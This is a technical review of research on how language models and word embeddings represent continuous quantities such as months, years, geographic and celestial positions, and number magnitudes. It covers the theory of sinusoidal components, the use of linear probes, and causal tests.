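In the example, M is 1.2. Training approximately finds vectors whose inner products reproduce this table as well as the number of dimensions allows. The principal components of the vectors are then eigenvectors of the table, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

### Why the components are waves

The main assumption is translation symmetry. Each word in a family, such as the months, has a position x on a continuum, and M_ij depends only on the distance between the two positions:

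M_ij = C(|x_i − x_j|).

April and June should attract each other as strongly as September and November do. The function C is the kernel.

For evenly spaced values on a cycle, this assumption determines the eigenvectors. Multiply the table by a vector whose entries are the complex wave e^(ikx):

Σ_j C(|x_i − x_j|)·e^(ikx_j) = e^(ikx_i)·Σ_a C(|a|)·e^(ika),

where a runs over the steps around the cycle. The last sum does not depend on i, so the wave comes back multiplied by a constant, which makes it an eigenvector. Its real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine. Every principal component is therefore a sinusoid of the value, and the kernel determines only how large each one is.

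Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrences of months and of years roughly follow an exponential kernel, C(Δ) = exp(−Δ/σ), where σ sets how quickly the attraction fades. For a cycle, they sum the kernel over all the ways around, since April is near both the January before it and the January after it. With positions scaled to run from −1 to 1, and with many values, the vector for x is proportional to

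(a₁ cos k₁x, a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₂ sin k₂x, …),

where k_n = πn and a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)).

Higher frequencies have smaller amplitudes. The first two components form a circle, and the later ones add ripples to it.

For an open range, such as historical years, the components alternate between sines and cosines:

(a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₃ sin k₃x, …),

with each wave shifted to average zero and rescaled to unit variance before its amplitude applies. The formula for a_n is the same, but the ends of the range now set the frequencies. They are the successive solutions of

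tan k = −σk for the sines, and tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines.

The first frequency always lies between π/2 and π, so the first component reverses direction before the ends of the range. For the years 1900 to 2000 with σ = 1, the attraction fades by a factor of e every 50 years. In this case k₁ ≈ 2.03, and the first component rises only from about 1911 to 1989. No single principal component ranks all the years correctly. The first accounts for about 45% of the variance of the vectors, the second for 20% and the third for 9%.

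Two-valued concepts are a special case of the same theory. In this theory, their vectors lie along a single direction because a cycle with two positions allows only one wave, which is +1 at one position and −1 at the other. In an appendix, Karkada and colleagues analyse a vocabulary in which each word has both a season and several two-valued attributes, such as singular or plural. Each attribute is represented along its own direction, and the season is represented by a set of sinusoids perpendicular to all of those directions.

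### Reading a coordinate from the waves

A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can still read the position. On a cycle, the best approximation to x is its Fourier series, and the nth sine accounts for a share 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x. A probe that sees only the first r components misses the shares of the higher frequencies. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a continuum with D dimensions, the squared error as a share of the variance is at most

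(6/π²) / [(r/V_D)^(1/D) − √D/2],

where V_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. For large r, this bound falls as r^(−1/D). The proof assumes that slower waves always have larger eigenvalues. The exponent reflects how many waves there are: on a two-dimensional map, the number of waves up to a given frequency grows with the square of the frequency. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many components for dates but four times as many for places.

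The proposition covers cyclic ranges, where the coordinate jumps from its highest value back to its lowest. This jump, which open ranges don't have, is hard to approximate with a sum of waves. The table gives the R² of the best linear probe, calculated from the formulas above for one-dimensional ranges with many values.

| Components | Cyclic range | Open range, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
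| 4 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.999 |

The first cyclic entry is the full circle from the earlier arc calculation. In the open case, four components are enough for an R² of 0.99, but a linear function of the year explains only 43% of the variance of the full vectors. This theory predicts a nearly perfect probe for a strongly curved code.

### Years, states and months

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, trained on 2.7 billion words of text. They measured the kernel from the co-occurrence counts, then compared the predicted curve with the vectors.

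For the years from 1700 to 2020, plotting one component against another gave the looping curves expected from two sinusoids of different frequencies. The curves had kinks at the two world wars. These kinks also support the explanation, because Wikipedia has so many articles on the wars that those years break the symmetry. The theory predicted the components' frequencies and relative sizes well, but not their absolute size. Linear probes trained on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 also improved with r at about the predicted rate.

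Hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, formed similar curves for months and years. Gemma splits years into digits, and years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar hidden states, a pattern the theory does not include.

The test on the 48 contiguous US states is looser. The states are not evenly spaced, so the components have no formula. Karkada and colleagues instead calculated them numerically from an exponential kernel, choosing its two parameters by eye. The leading components should vary slowly across the map, and they did in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma. In Gemma, the researchers set aside the largest component, which separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. The agreement is visual, and many smooth kernels would presumably also produce slow variation.

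In a more surprising experiment, Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, so the table no longer held direct information about which months belong together. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original statistics.

The explanation is that many other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. Suppose that word i has a favourite time t_i, and that its probability at time t is

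P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over t gives

P_ij = P_i·P_j·[1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)·g(u + Δ) over the year. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the shared hidden variable and no longer a separate assumption. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries of the table. With enough seasonal words, the deletion barely moves the leading eigenvectors.

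Two further tests support this account. Twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, even without the month pairs. The order was lost when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. For continuous quantities, this may remove the need for counterfactual pairs. The year 1969 has no opposite, but thousands of names, inventions and events are more common near it than far from it, and together they can determine its position.

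### What a bend is good for

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* instead considers what curves would let a model do. Its continuous correspondence hypothesis is the assumption, described earlier, that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the inverse is also continuous, so the vectors have the same topology as the values, and the curve for an interval never crosses itself. The hypothesis does not restrict how much the curve bends, so both a simple arc and the sinusoids above, once rescaled to length 1, would satisfy it.

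The paper bases its argument for bending on the fact that the next layer of the network begins with a linear operation. If later computations needed only z, an arc with one coordinate proportional to z would be enough. If they need other functions of z, such as all polynomials up to degree p, the model can use coordinates proportional to 1, z, z², …, z^p, plus one more to keep the length constant. The curve then spans p + 2 dimensions, and a linear operation can produce any of those polynomials.

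One such function is whether a year falls in the Second World War, which is high from 1939 to 1945 and low elsewhere. A weighted sum of enough sine and cosine waves can approximate this function, but a linear function of the year cannot. Waves also make some arithmetic linear. For example, moving a month forward by five rotates each sine and cosine pair by a fixed angle, so a single matrix works for every starting month.

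This argument explains why a curve would be useful, but not how training would produce one. The word-vector results also weaken it as an explanation of where curves come from, because word2vec has no later layers that could use the extra functions, yet its vectors still form curves. Usefulness may still affect which curves a language model keeps or sharpens in its middle layers.

### Where the two theories part

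Both theories use logarithms of probability ratios, and both allow a linear probe to succeed. They predict different shapes because they assume different relations between those logarithms and distance. If the logarithm falls with the square of the distance, as in the Gaussian example, only the term x_i·x_j/s² depends on both values together. This term is a product of one number for each value, so a single dimension can represent it. Zimmermann and colleagues, in their main theorem, and Reizinger and colleagues assume this kind of relation on a sphere, where the squared terms are constant. An exponential kernel is not a finite sum of such products. It has a sharp corner at distance zero, and representing the corner takes more dimensions as the values become more finely spaced. In the example with σ = 1 and one vector per year, each step from one year to the next is almost perpendicular to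 the step before, as with the Laplace distribution.

The two theories can agree when the hidden points lie on a circle. If the points follow the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the logarithm of the probability ratio is κ cos(θ − θ̃) plus a constant, which depends only on distance and contains a single frequency. Both theories then predict a plain circle. This code is linear in the point (cos θ, sin θ) but not in the angle θ, so whether it counts as linear depends on which of the two a researcher takes to be the hidden variable.

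The measured co-occurrences favour the exponential kernel, and therefore the curve. But Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word-embedding models. The agreement with Gemma is empirical, and a language model's hidden states depend on context in ways that pair counts cannot capture. For example, "May" is also a verb, which pulls its word vector off the circle of months. When the prompt was only a month's name, "May" stayed out of place in every layer of Gemma. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer, and the months came closer to a circle.

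## Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark's study of places and dates used the linear probes that raised the question of how models represent continuous quantities. They asked whether language models contain a literal map of the world, and tried to extract one from Llama 2.

### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark built six data sets of names, each with a known location or date. Three cover places in the whole world, the United States and New York City, ranging from cities and lakes to schools and bridges. The dates in the other three are the death years of historical figures since 1000 BC, the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

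Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through Llama 2 without any other text and saved the hidden state of its last token at every layer. They then used ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date, from these states. The table gives R² on held-out names for the layer 60% of the way through the model. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with 256 hidden units.

| Data set | Names | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
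|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Prompting for the information, as in "What is the latitude and longitude of", made almost no difference, so the model seems to compute the information from the name alone. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² considerably.

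Gurnee and Tegmark took the small gains from nonlinear probes as strong evidence that the representation is linear, "or at the very least" linearly decodable. Only the weaker conclusion is safe, because a nonlinear probe can gain little over a linear one even when the representation is curved. On the half circle of years discussed earlier, it gains only 0.014. For world places, the nonlinear probe gained between 0.015 and 0.020 in all three model sizes, so a slightly curved representation would also fit these results.

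### What each control rules out

To check that the probes were not memorising, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the largest principal components of the hidden states. With few components, the probes ranked places and dates fairly well, but they needed many more to do comparably well on R². Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model represents space and time in its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into degrees and years. A curved or unevenly spaced representation would also make the order easier to recover than the values.

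A more serious worry, which they raised themselves, is that the model might only represent which country a place is in. If it has a separate yes-or-no direction for each country, a probe could score very well by giving each direction a weight equal to that country's average latitude, even though the model itself doesn't represent latitude.

To test this, they left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest and applied it to the missing country. They did the same with states, boroughs and periods. For each name, the error is the share of names whose predictions fall closer to its true point than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages for the 70B model.

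| Data set | Block left out | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films, books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes placed countries and states left out of training correctly only in relative terms. They usually put a country in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not at its actual coordinates. This rules out a separate, unrelated direction for each country, because a probe would have no weight for a country it had never seen, but the model could still have directions for larger regions. A direction for Scandinavia, for example, would let a probe place Norway near Sweden. Accuracy fell very little when a period was left out,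 but a missing century usually has data on both sides, so this tests only interpolation.

Another test left out whole types of names, such as natural landmarks. For world places, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so cities and lakes largely share the same directions. Transfer was worse for songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

None of these tests show that the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe's. In the 7B model, one neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. When they fixed that activation at different values in prompts that ended "was written in 19", the most likely decade changed. When they set a "space neuron" to zero, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" in a sentence that calls Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.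 This is good evidence that such neurons matter, but a neuron responds to a single direction whether the states lie on a line, on a curve or in clusters, so these results don't show which arrangement the model has.

### Spelling and word associations

A name's spelling can predict a lot about a place. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same targets using only counts of two- to four-character sequences. R² was 0.61 for world places, 0.60 for historical figures, 0.46 for US places and 0.45 for headlines, but only 0.16 for songs, films and books. For world and US places, probes on Llama still explained 63 to 77% of the variance that spelling did not.

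For New York City, by contrast, spelling scored 0.33, above the 7B model's 0.22 and within the margin of error of the 70B model's 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. Neither these scores nor the poor results for missing boroughs give evidence for that.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a stronger baseline, static word vectors such as those from word2vec. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years. Vectors trained for whole Wikipedia articles reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for death years, because they distinguish people or places with the same name. Llama 2 7B reached about 0.90 and 0.82 on the same names. Its median error for places was much smaller, at 758 km compared with 2,448 km.

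Most of the R² can therefore come from word associations. This weakens the claim that the model has learned more than the statistics of text, but it does not show what shape the representation has. Word vectors can also be arranged like a map, as Karkada and colleagues found for US states.

### A noisy coordinate or a coarse category

These results could mean that the model represents a coordinate with a good deal of noise, or that it mainly represents a coarse category, such as a country or an era, with some order inside each category. Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture is close to the second reading. They suggest a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales.

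Barenholtz shows that using only a place's country, and predicting that country's average position, gives an R² of 0.96. Predicting death years from the century alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predictions and the true values was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within centuries, the correlation for death years was 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the model's advantage over word vectors comes mostly from sorting into coarse categories.

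But a noisy coordinate would also do badly within small groups. Suppose a probe reads the true value plus random noise unrelated to the group, and let g be the share of the variance that lies within groups. The correlation within groups should then be

r = √( g / (g + (1 − R²)/R²) ).

For death years, g is 0.004 and Llama's R² is 0.78, so r should be about 0.12, which is what Barenholtz measured. For Pythia 2.8B, a smaller language model, the predicted and measured values are both 0.10. A timeline with this much noise could not order years within a century any more accurately, so the weak order is no evidence against a timeline. Century categories alone would give a correlation near zero.

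The noisy coordinate fits the results for places less well. The formula predicts 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude, well above the measured 0.35 and 0.23. The probe's predictions depend on the country more than random noise would explain.

Barenholtz also removed from the hidden states everything that a linear function of the country or century could predict, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. Both readings predict this drop, because only about 4% of the variance in latitude remains after accounting for country, and only 0.4% of the variance in death years remains after accounting for century.

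A new probe, fitted to what remained, ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. A single direction distinguishes north from south inside many countries at once, which country categories cannot explain, though categories for states and provinces might. The original probe probably did worse because it had to separate countries first. A coarse category with local order seems to describe places better than a noisy coordinate does, but for dates the noisy coordinate is at least as good.

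Research on newer models has not resolved this. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a linear world map in all 17 models they tested, which came from five families and had 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. R² for latitude and longitude ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, and was near zero when they shuffled the labels. They used only 45 cities, so many probably had no other city from the same country in the data used to fit the map. Country categories would not have helped predict the coordinates of those cities, but categories for larger regions could have.

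Models' answers show a similar pattern. In *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand GPS coordinates, every model identified the right city less than 25% of the time, but 80.4% of the answers that missed the city still had the right country. This also fits both readings, since a guess 100 km off is usually still in the right country.

### Beyond the range of the training data

Barenholtz tested extrapolation by leaving out whole continents. Llama's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than always guessing the mean. With the Americas left out, the median longitude error for places there was 152.5°, about the difference in longitude between New York and India.

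Results for dates were slightly better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left one period out of training at a time. Llama's R² was 0.19, compared with 0.78 when the probe was trained on every period. For people who died after 1814, the median error was 337 years.

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with a method much closer to the binary theory. They used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector. They took a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a period, added up the vector differences between the texts in each pair, and ranked all other texts along the resulting direction. For US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the best model's ranking largely matched the true order.

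For daily news from 2020 to 2025, these directions ordered dates between the chosen endpoints but not reliably beyond them. A direction built from nearby dates worked better than one built for the whole period. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode a local order, which probably reflects changing topics rather than an abstract scale of time.

Their method treats "early" and "late" as the two values of a binary concept, and it works within a bounded range. A curve or a piecewise code would explain both the failure to extrapolate and the advantage of local directions. But a probe can also fail to extrapolate along a straight line if it relies partly on other cues, such as the vocabulary of an era, that do not extend beyond its training data.

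### The years of the twentieth century

The vectors for the years themselves give more direct evidence of a curve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the vectors for 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* scales these vectors to length 1 and plots their first three principal components. The years form a curve that winds through all three dimensions.

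To measure the order, the paper ranks the years by their distance from 1900 along the curve. The rank correlation with calendar order is above 0.99. Scaling the vectors to equal length forces the curve to bend somewhat, but a shallow arc in two dimensions would satisfy that constraint, so the extra winding comes from the model or the autoencoder.

Distances along the curve match differences in log(2019 − year) with a correlation of 0.99, but have no regular relation to differences in years. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so this is the logarithm of how long before the model's release a year was. On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909: ln(29/20) ≈ 0.37 compared with ln(119/110) ≈ 0.08.

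Even if straightened, the curve would therefore not encode the year linearly. It also departs from the translation symmetry in Karkada and colleagues' theory, which would give equal steps. The exact formula needs testing elsewhere, since it was chosen after the fact and GPT-2 small is a small, old model.

This result does not contradict the high R² on Llama, since a linear probe can predict dates well even when their representations lie along a curve. The Llama probes also predict dates from the names of people and songs rather than year tokens, and a model could represent the two differently.

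### Longitude and the night sky

Longitude should be a good test for curvature because it wraps around. A flat map that ends at 180° puts Alaska and eastern Siberia at opposite edges. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted latitude and longitude as coordinates on a flat map, and their high scores do not rule out a globe. Most of the world's land lies within about 270° of longitude, from California to eastern Australia, and a linear probe still reaches 0.90 on three quarters of a circle, as calculated earlier. But on a plain circle, a nonlinear probe could improve on the linear one by far more than the 0.015 they found, so if the model uses a globe, the globe must bend through further dimensions.

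To look for the loop directly, Feuerstein and colleagues built a direction from cities near Tokyo and cities near Manhattan, then ranked the cities that lie between them across the Pacific. On a flat map, Los Angeles would rank beyond Manhattan because its longitude is further from Tokyo's. The ranking instead closely followed the route across the Pacific, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85. They take this as a sign that longitude may be circular, and plan further tests.

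The clearest evidence for a closed, curved map concerns the stars. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts about neighbours in the sky, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They used linear regression to predict each object's position, as a point on a sphere in three dimensions, from the top eight principal components of the hidden states. They left out each object in turn and predicted its position with a regression fitted to the others.

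In six of the seven models, R² reached 65 to 85% at the best layers, with median angular errors of 12 to 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15°, so the map is coarse but recognisable. Berdnikov and Liokumovich could not explain why OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the exception.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich then checked whether a flat star chart could produce the same result. Astronomers give positions in right ascension and declination, the sky's versions of longitude and latitude. Objects at 1° and 359° of right ascension are far apart on a flat chart but neighbours on the sphere. They modelled the squared distances between hidden states as a weighted sum of squared differences in the coordinates of the flat chart and the sphere. They set declination aside because it is almost the same in both maps. Right ascension received a weight of zero or less, while the sphere's coordinates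 kept clearly positive weights. A flat chart is therefore absent from these eight components, though it could exist elsewhere in the hidden state.

The map's purpose is less clear. When asked directly, models that reason before answering located most stars to within 1°, far more accurately than the map did. When the prompts were about other subjects, such as an object's temperature or age, the map almost disappeared from the top eight components.

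The log-odds account may explain why the map depends so strongly on the prompt. After "the closest constellation to X is", the model must predict the name of a neighbour. Suppose the probability of each name falls off with distance on the sphere as Zimmermann and colleagues assume for related observations. The log-odds of any two constellations are then linear in X's position on the sphere, so the part of the context vector that affects these names must be a linear image of the sphere. The map would then represent the coming answer rather than a stored chart. To test this, researchers could check whether the map's directions match the unembedding vectors of the constellations' names. Berdnikov and Liokumovich list a similar question as open.

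## Number magnitudes

Published results disagree on how language models represent the magnitude of numbers. Numbers should be an easier test of how models represent a quantity than song release years, because the value is written in the numeral, while a model given a song title has to supply the year itself.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, concluded that models represent number values linearly. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found a logarithmic representation, in which consecutive numbers get closer together as they grow larger. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to reconcile these findings with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perceived magnitudes relate to physical ones. Yuchi and colleagues probed numbers in ordinary and scientific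 notation.

| Study | Models | Numbers | What the researchers fitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B | 2 to 10 digits, in addition questions | log₂ of the number, from the hidden state | High R² at every layer, but under half of the readings within 1% |
| Yuchi and colleagues | Mistral 7B, best layer | 2 to 9 digits in both notations; numbers in arXiv papers | log₂ of the number, from the hidden state | R² above 0.998; R² of 0.51 in the papers |
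| AlQuabeh and colleagues | Six models of up to 8 billion parameters | 1 to 20, and numbers near larger powers of ten | Spacing along the first principal component | Close to logarithmic, or tighter |
| Cacioli | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, chat versions | 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 | Distances between hidden states | For Llama, R² of 0.83–0.88 from differences in logarithms, 0.14–0.32 from plain differences |

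### Linear in the logarithm

Despite the title of their paper, Zhu and colleagues fitted the logarithm of each number rather than its value, because the numbers ranged from tens to billions. On the original scale, a 1% error in a ten-digit number is larger than any seven-digit number, so the largest numbers would determine the fit.

Their probes therefore support h ≈ c + v·log x, a linear code for log x. This code has a single direction along which the number always increases, but equal steps multiply the number instead of adding to it. The counterfactual pairs (10, 20) and (300, 600) differ by the same vector because both double the number. The vector for adding one shrinks as the number grows, so the step from 500 to 501 is only about a tenth as long as the step from 50 to 51. Adding the vectors for 20 and 30 also does not give the vector for 50, because log 20 + log 30 = log 600.

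A high R² is also easy to reach on this scale. Suppose a probe could detect only how many digits a number has, and the numbers of each length are spread evenly. For lengths of 2 to 10 digits, the variance of log₁₀ x is 6.67 between lengths and 0.07 within them, so the probe would reach

R² = 6.67 / (6.67 + 0.07) ≈ 0.99,

although its estimates would typically be off by a factor of 1.8. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, Zhu and colleagues saw nearly this pattern, with similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the predictions followed the values closely. As a control, they fitted probes to a random number with the same number of digits as the real one. The real number was always easier to predict, so the hidden states contain more than length.

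Precision is a stricter test than R². Yuchi and colleagues predicted numbers from the best layer of Mistral 7B with a median error of 2.3%, which is about 1 for a number near 43 but 230 for a number near 10,000. Comparing two numbers by their predicted logarithms was no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. For numbers in scientific papers, the median error was 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in these papers play many different roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces.

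Zhu and colleagues also found that a nonlinear probe did no better than a linear one, and took this as evidence of a linear code. But the comparison cannot rule out other codes for the later digits, because those digits barely affect the logarithm the probes predict. Changing the last digit of a ten-digit number changes its logarithm by less than one part in a billion, so a probe that decoded this digit perfectly would be barely more accurate than one that ignored it.

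### How straight a logarithm looks

Cacioli reconciles the linear and logarithmic findings by proposing that the code is logarithmic over a wide range but almost linear over a short one. To see how well this works, suppose a model stores exactly log x and a researcher fits a linear regression to predict x from it, weighting all whole numbers in each range equally.

| Range | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
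| 50 to 100 | 0.992 | 1.3 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.92 | 7 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.76 | 141 |

In noisy data, a logarithm would be hard to tell from a straight line between 50 and 100. Between 1 and 1,000, the line fits badly, predicting −1,013 for the number 1 and 755 for 1,000. R² also depends on the choice of test numbers, and drops to 0.62 if they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000.

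The argument is sound, but it does not explain the result it was meant to explain. Cacioli says Zhu and colleagues found that a linear target fits better than a logarithmic one, but they used the logarithm throughout. Their numbers also span nine orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range for a local approximation to help. Their result was already compatible with the finding of AlQuabeh and colleagues. The argument is more useful for studies that fit the plain value over a short range.

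### Magnitude or length

AlQuabeh and colleagues gave each model a prompt of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", with numbers in place of the letters, and recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign. They projected the states onto the first principal component and measured how the gap between groups of numbers changed with each tenfold increase. A linear encoding of x would make each gap 10 times the previous one, while a logarithmic encoding would keep the gaps equal, for a ratio of 1. The measured ratios were all far from 10, at 0.54 for Pythia 2.8B, 0.58 for GPT-2 Large, 0.83 for Llama 2 7B, 1.05 for Mistral 7B, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.33 for Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the projections barely followed numerical order, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

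AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with partial least squares, which chooses the projection that varies most with a given target, here the plain value. The ratios rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. They conclude that supervised probes can hide the compression. If the hidden states lay on one straight line with logarithmic spacing, every projection would also have logarithmic spacing. The change in the ratios therefore suggests that the states bend through more than one dimension, although noise may also have let the supervised projection overfit the largest numbers.

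The numbers are near powers of ten, so each group is also about one digit longer than the one before, which makes it difficult to separate magnitude from length. The control for this was random strings of letters of matching lengths. In Pythia and Mistral, these strings also lined up by length, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and ratios of 0.53 and 0.60. A compressed line can therefore arise without numbers, at least in those two models.

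Cacioli's study better separates magnitude from digit count. It uses the distances between the hidden states for pairs of numbers, and estimates how much of the variance in those distances each factor explains beyond the other. The difference in log-magnitude explains 55–63% and the difference in digit count 8–15%. Restricting the analysis to single-token numbers made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the distances reflect more than length. But many arrangements of hidden states have similar distances, so Cacioli claims only that the distances are compressed, not that the model stores a logarithm as a single number.

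The study also could hardly have detected a code for the last digit, because 15 is the only one of its 17 numbers from 10 upwards that does not end in zero. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the smooth curves fitted poorly. They never did, so the study provides no evidence that such patterns are absent.

Training data may explain the compression. In six million whole numbers from web text, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n^(−0.77). When small numbers are much more common, a system with limited capacity can reduce its average error by spacing the small numbers further apart, and for frequencies near 1/n the best spacing is logarithmic. The study did not vary the training data, so the evidence is only correlational. Durations and distances also had logarithmic spacing, but the code does not seem to be a general scale of amounts. Representations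 of the same amount in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than those of different amounts in the same unit.

### A circle for each digit

An axis with an error of a few percent is too imprecise for exact arithmetic, yet models often add three-digit numbers correctly. Levy and Geva (2024) note in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that when the right answer is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. For sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

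Comparisons show the same pattern. Levy and Geva asked a model which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in only one digit. The model was wrong 6% of the time when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit did and 8% when the hundreds digit did. If it compared positions on a magnitude axis, differences in the hundreds should have been the easiest to judge.

They therefore looked for a separate circle for each digit. Their probe is a linear map from the hidden state to two coordinates, trained to output

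(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

for a digit t. The angle of the output gives the digit, and one probe for each place gives the whole number. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Most other bases gave less than 20%. A single circle for the entire value succeeded less than 1% of the time, but this says little about a coarse magnitude axis, because the probe had to pick the exact number out of 2,000.

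To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the signs of both coordinates of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit, wrapping around after 9. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable change along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the high failure rate suggests that the model also represents the number in some other form.

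### A helix with several periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine circles with a magnitude axis. They studied additions of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the hidden states after the first layer repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, while the first principal component rose roughly in a line. They modelled the hidden state for a number a as

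h(a) = C·(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a fitted matrix. With only one period this would be an ordinary helix, a circle that advances along a straight axis. The full version has nine functions of a.

Their causal test used activation patching. They ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the fitted state for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. For GPT-J, at the best layer for each method, patching in the real hidden state raised the score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. A nine-term polynomial in a, which can closely approximate a line or a gentle curve, raised it by only 3.09. The circles without the linear term raised it by 6.83, so most of what GPT-J uses to add is periodic.

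A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone does not explain why the formula works. Removing the helix from the hidden state damaged addition about as much as removing the entire state. But the helix is not a complete account of numbers, because nine principal components worked better for multiplying by 1.5 and for dividing by 5 and rounding down. In the division task, the polynomial did exactly as well as the helix, perhaps because the answer depends more on the number's size than on its last digit.

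Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested why a model might not add numbers just by using their positions along a line. They fitted a line to 50 principal components of GPT-J's hidden states for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. For sums below 100, adding positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. That low accuracy is about what we should expect from an R² of 0.997. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so the typical error for one number is 28.9·√0.003 ≈ 1.6, and two errors combine to about 2.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the sum is within half a unit of the right answer only 18% of the time.

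The R² of 0.997 is weak evidence for a straight line, since fitting 50 weights to 100 numbers would give an R² of about 0.5 even on random labels. Distances between the hidden states also grew more slowly than the differences between the numbers, which fits the compression that AlQuabeh and colleagues found.

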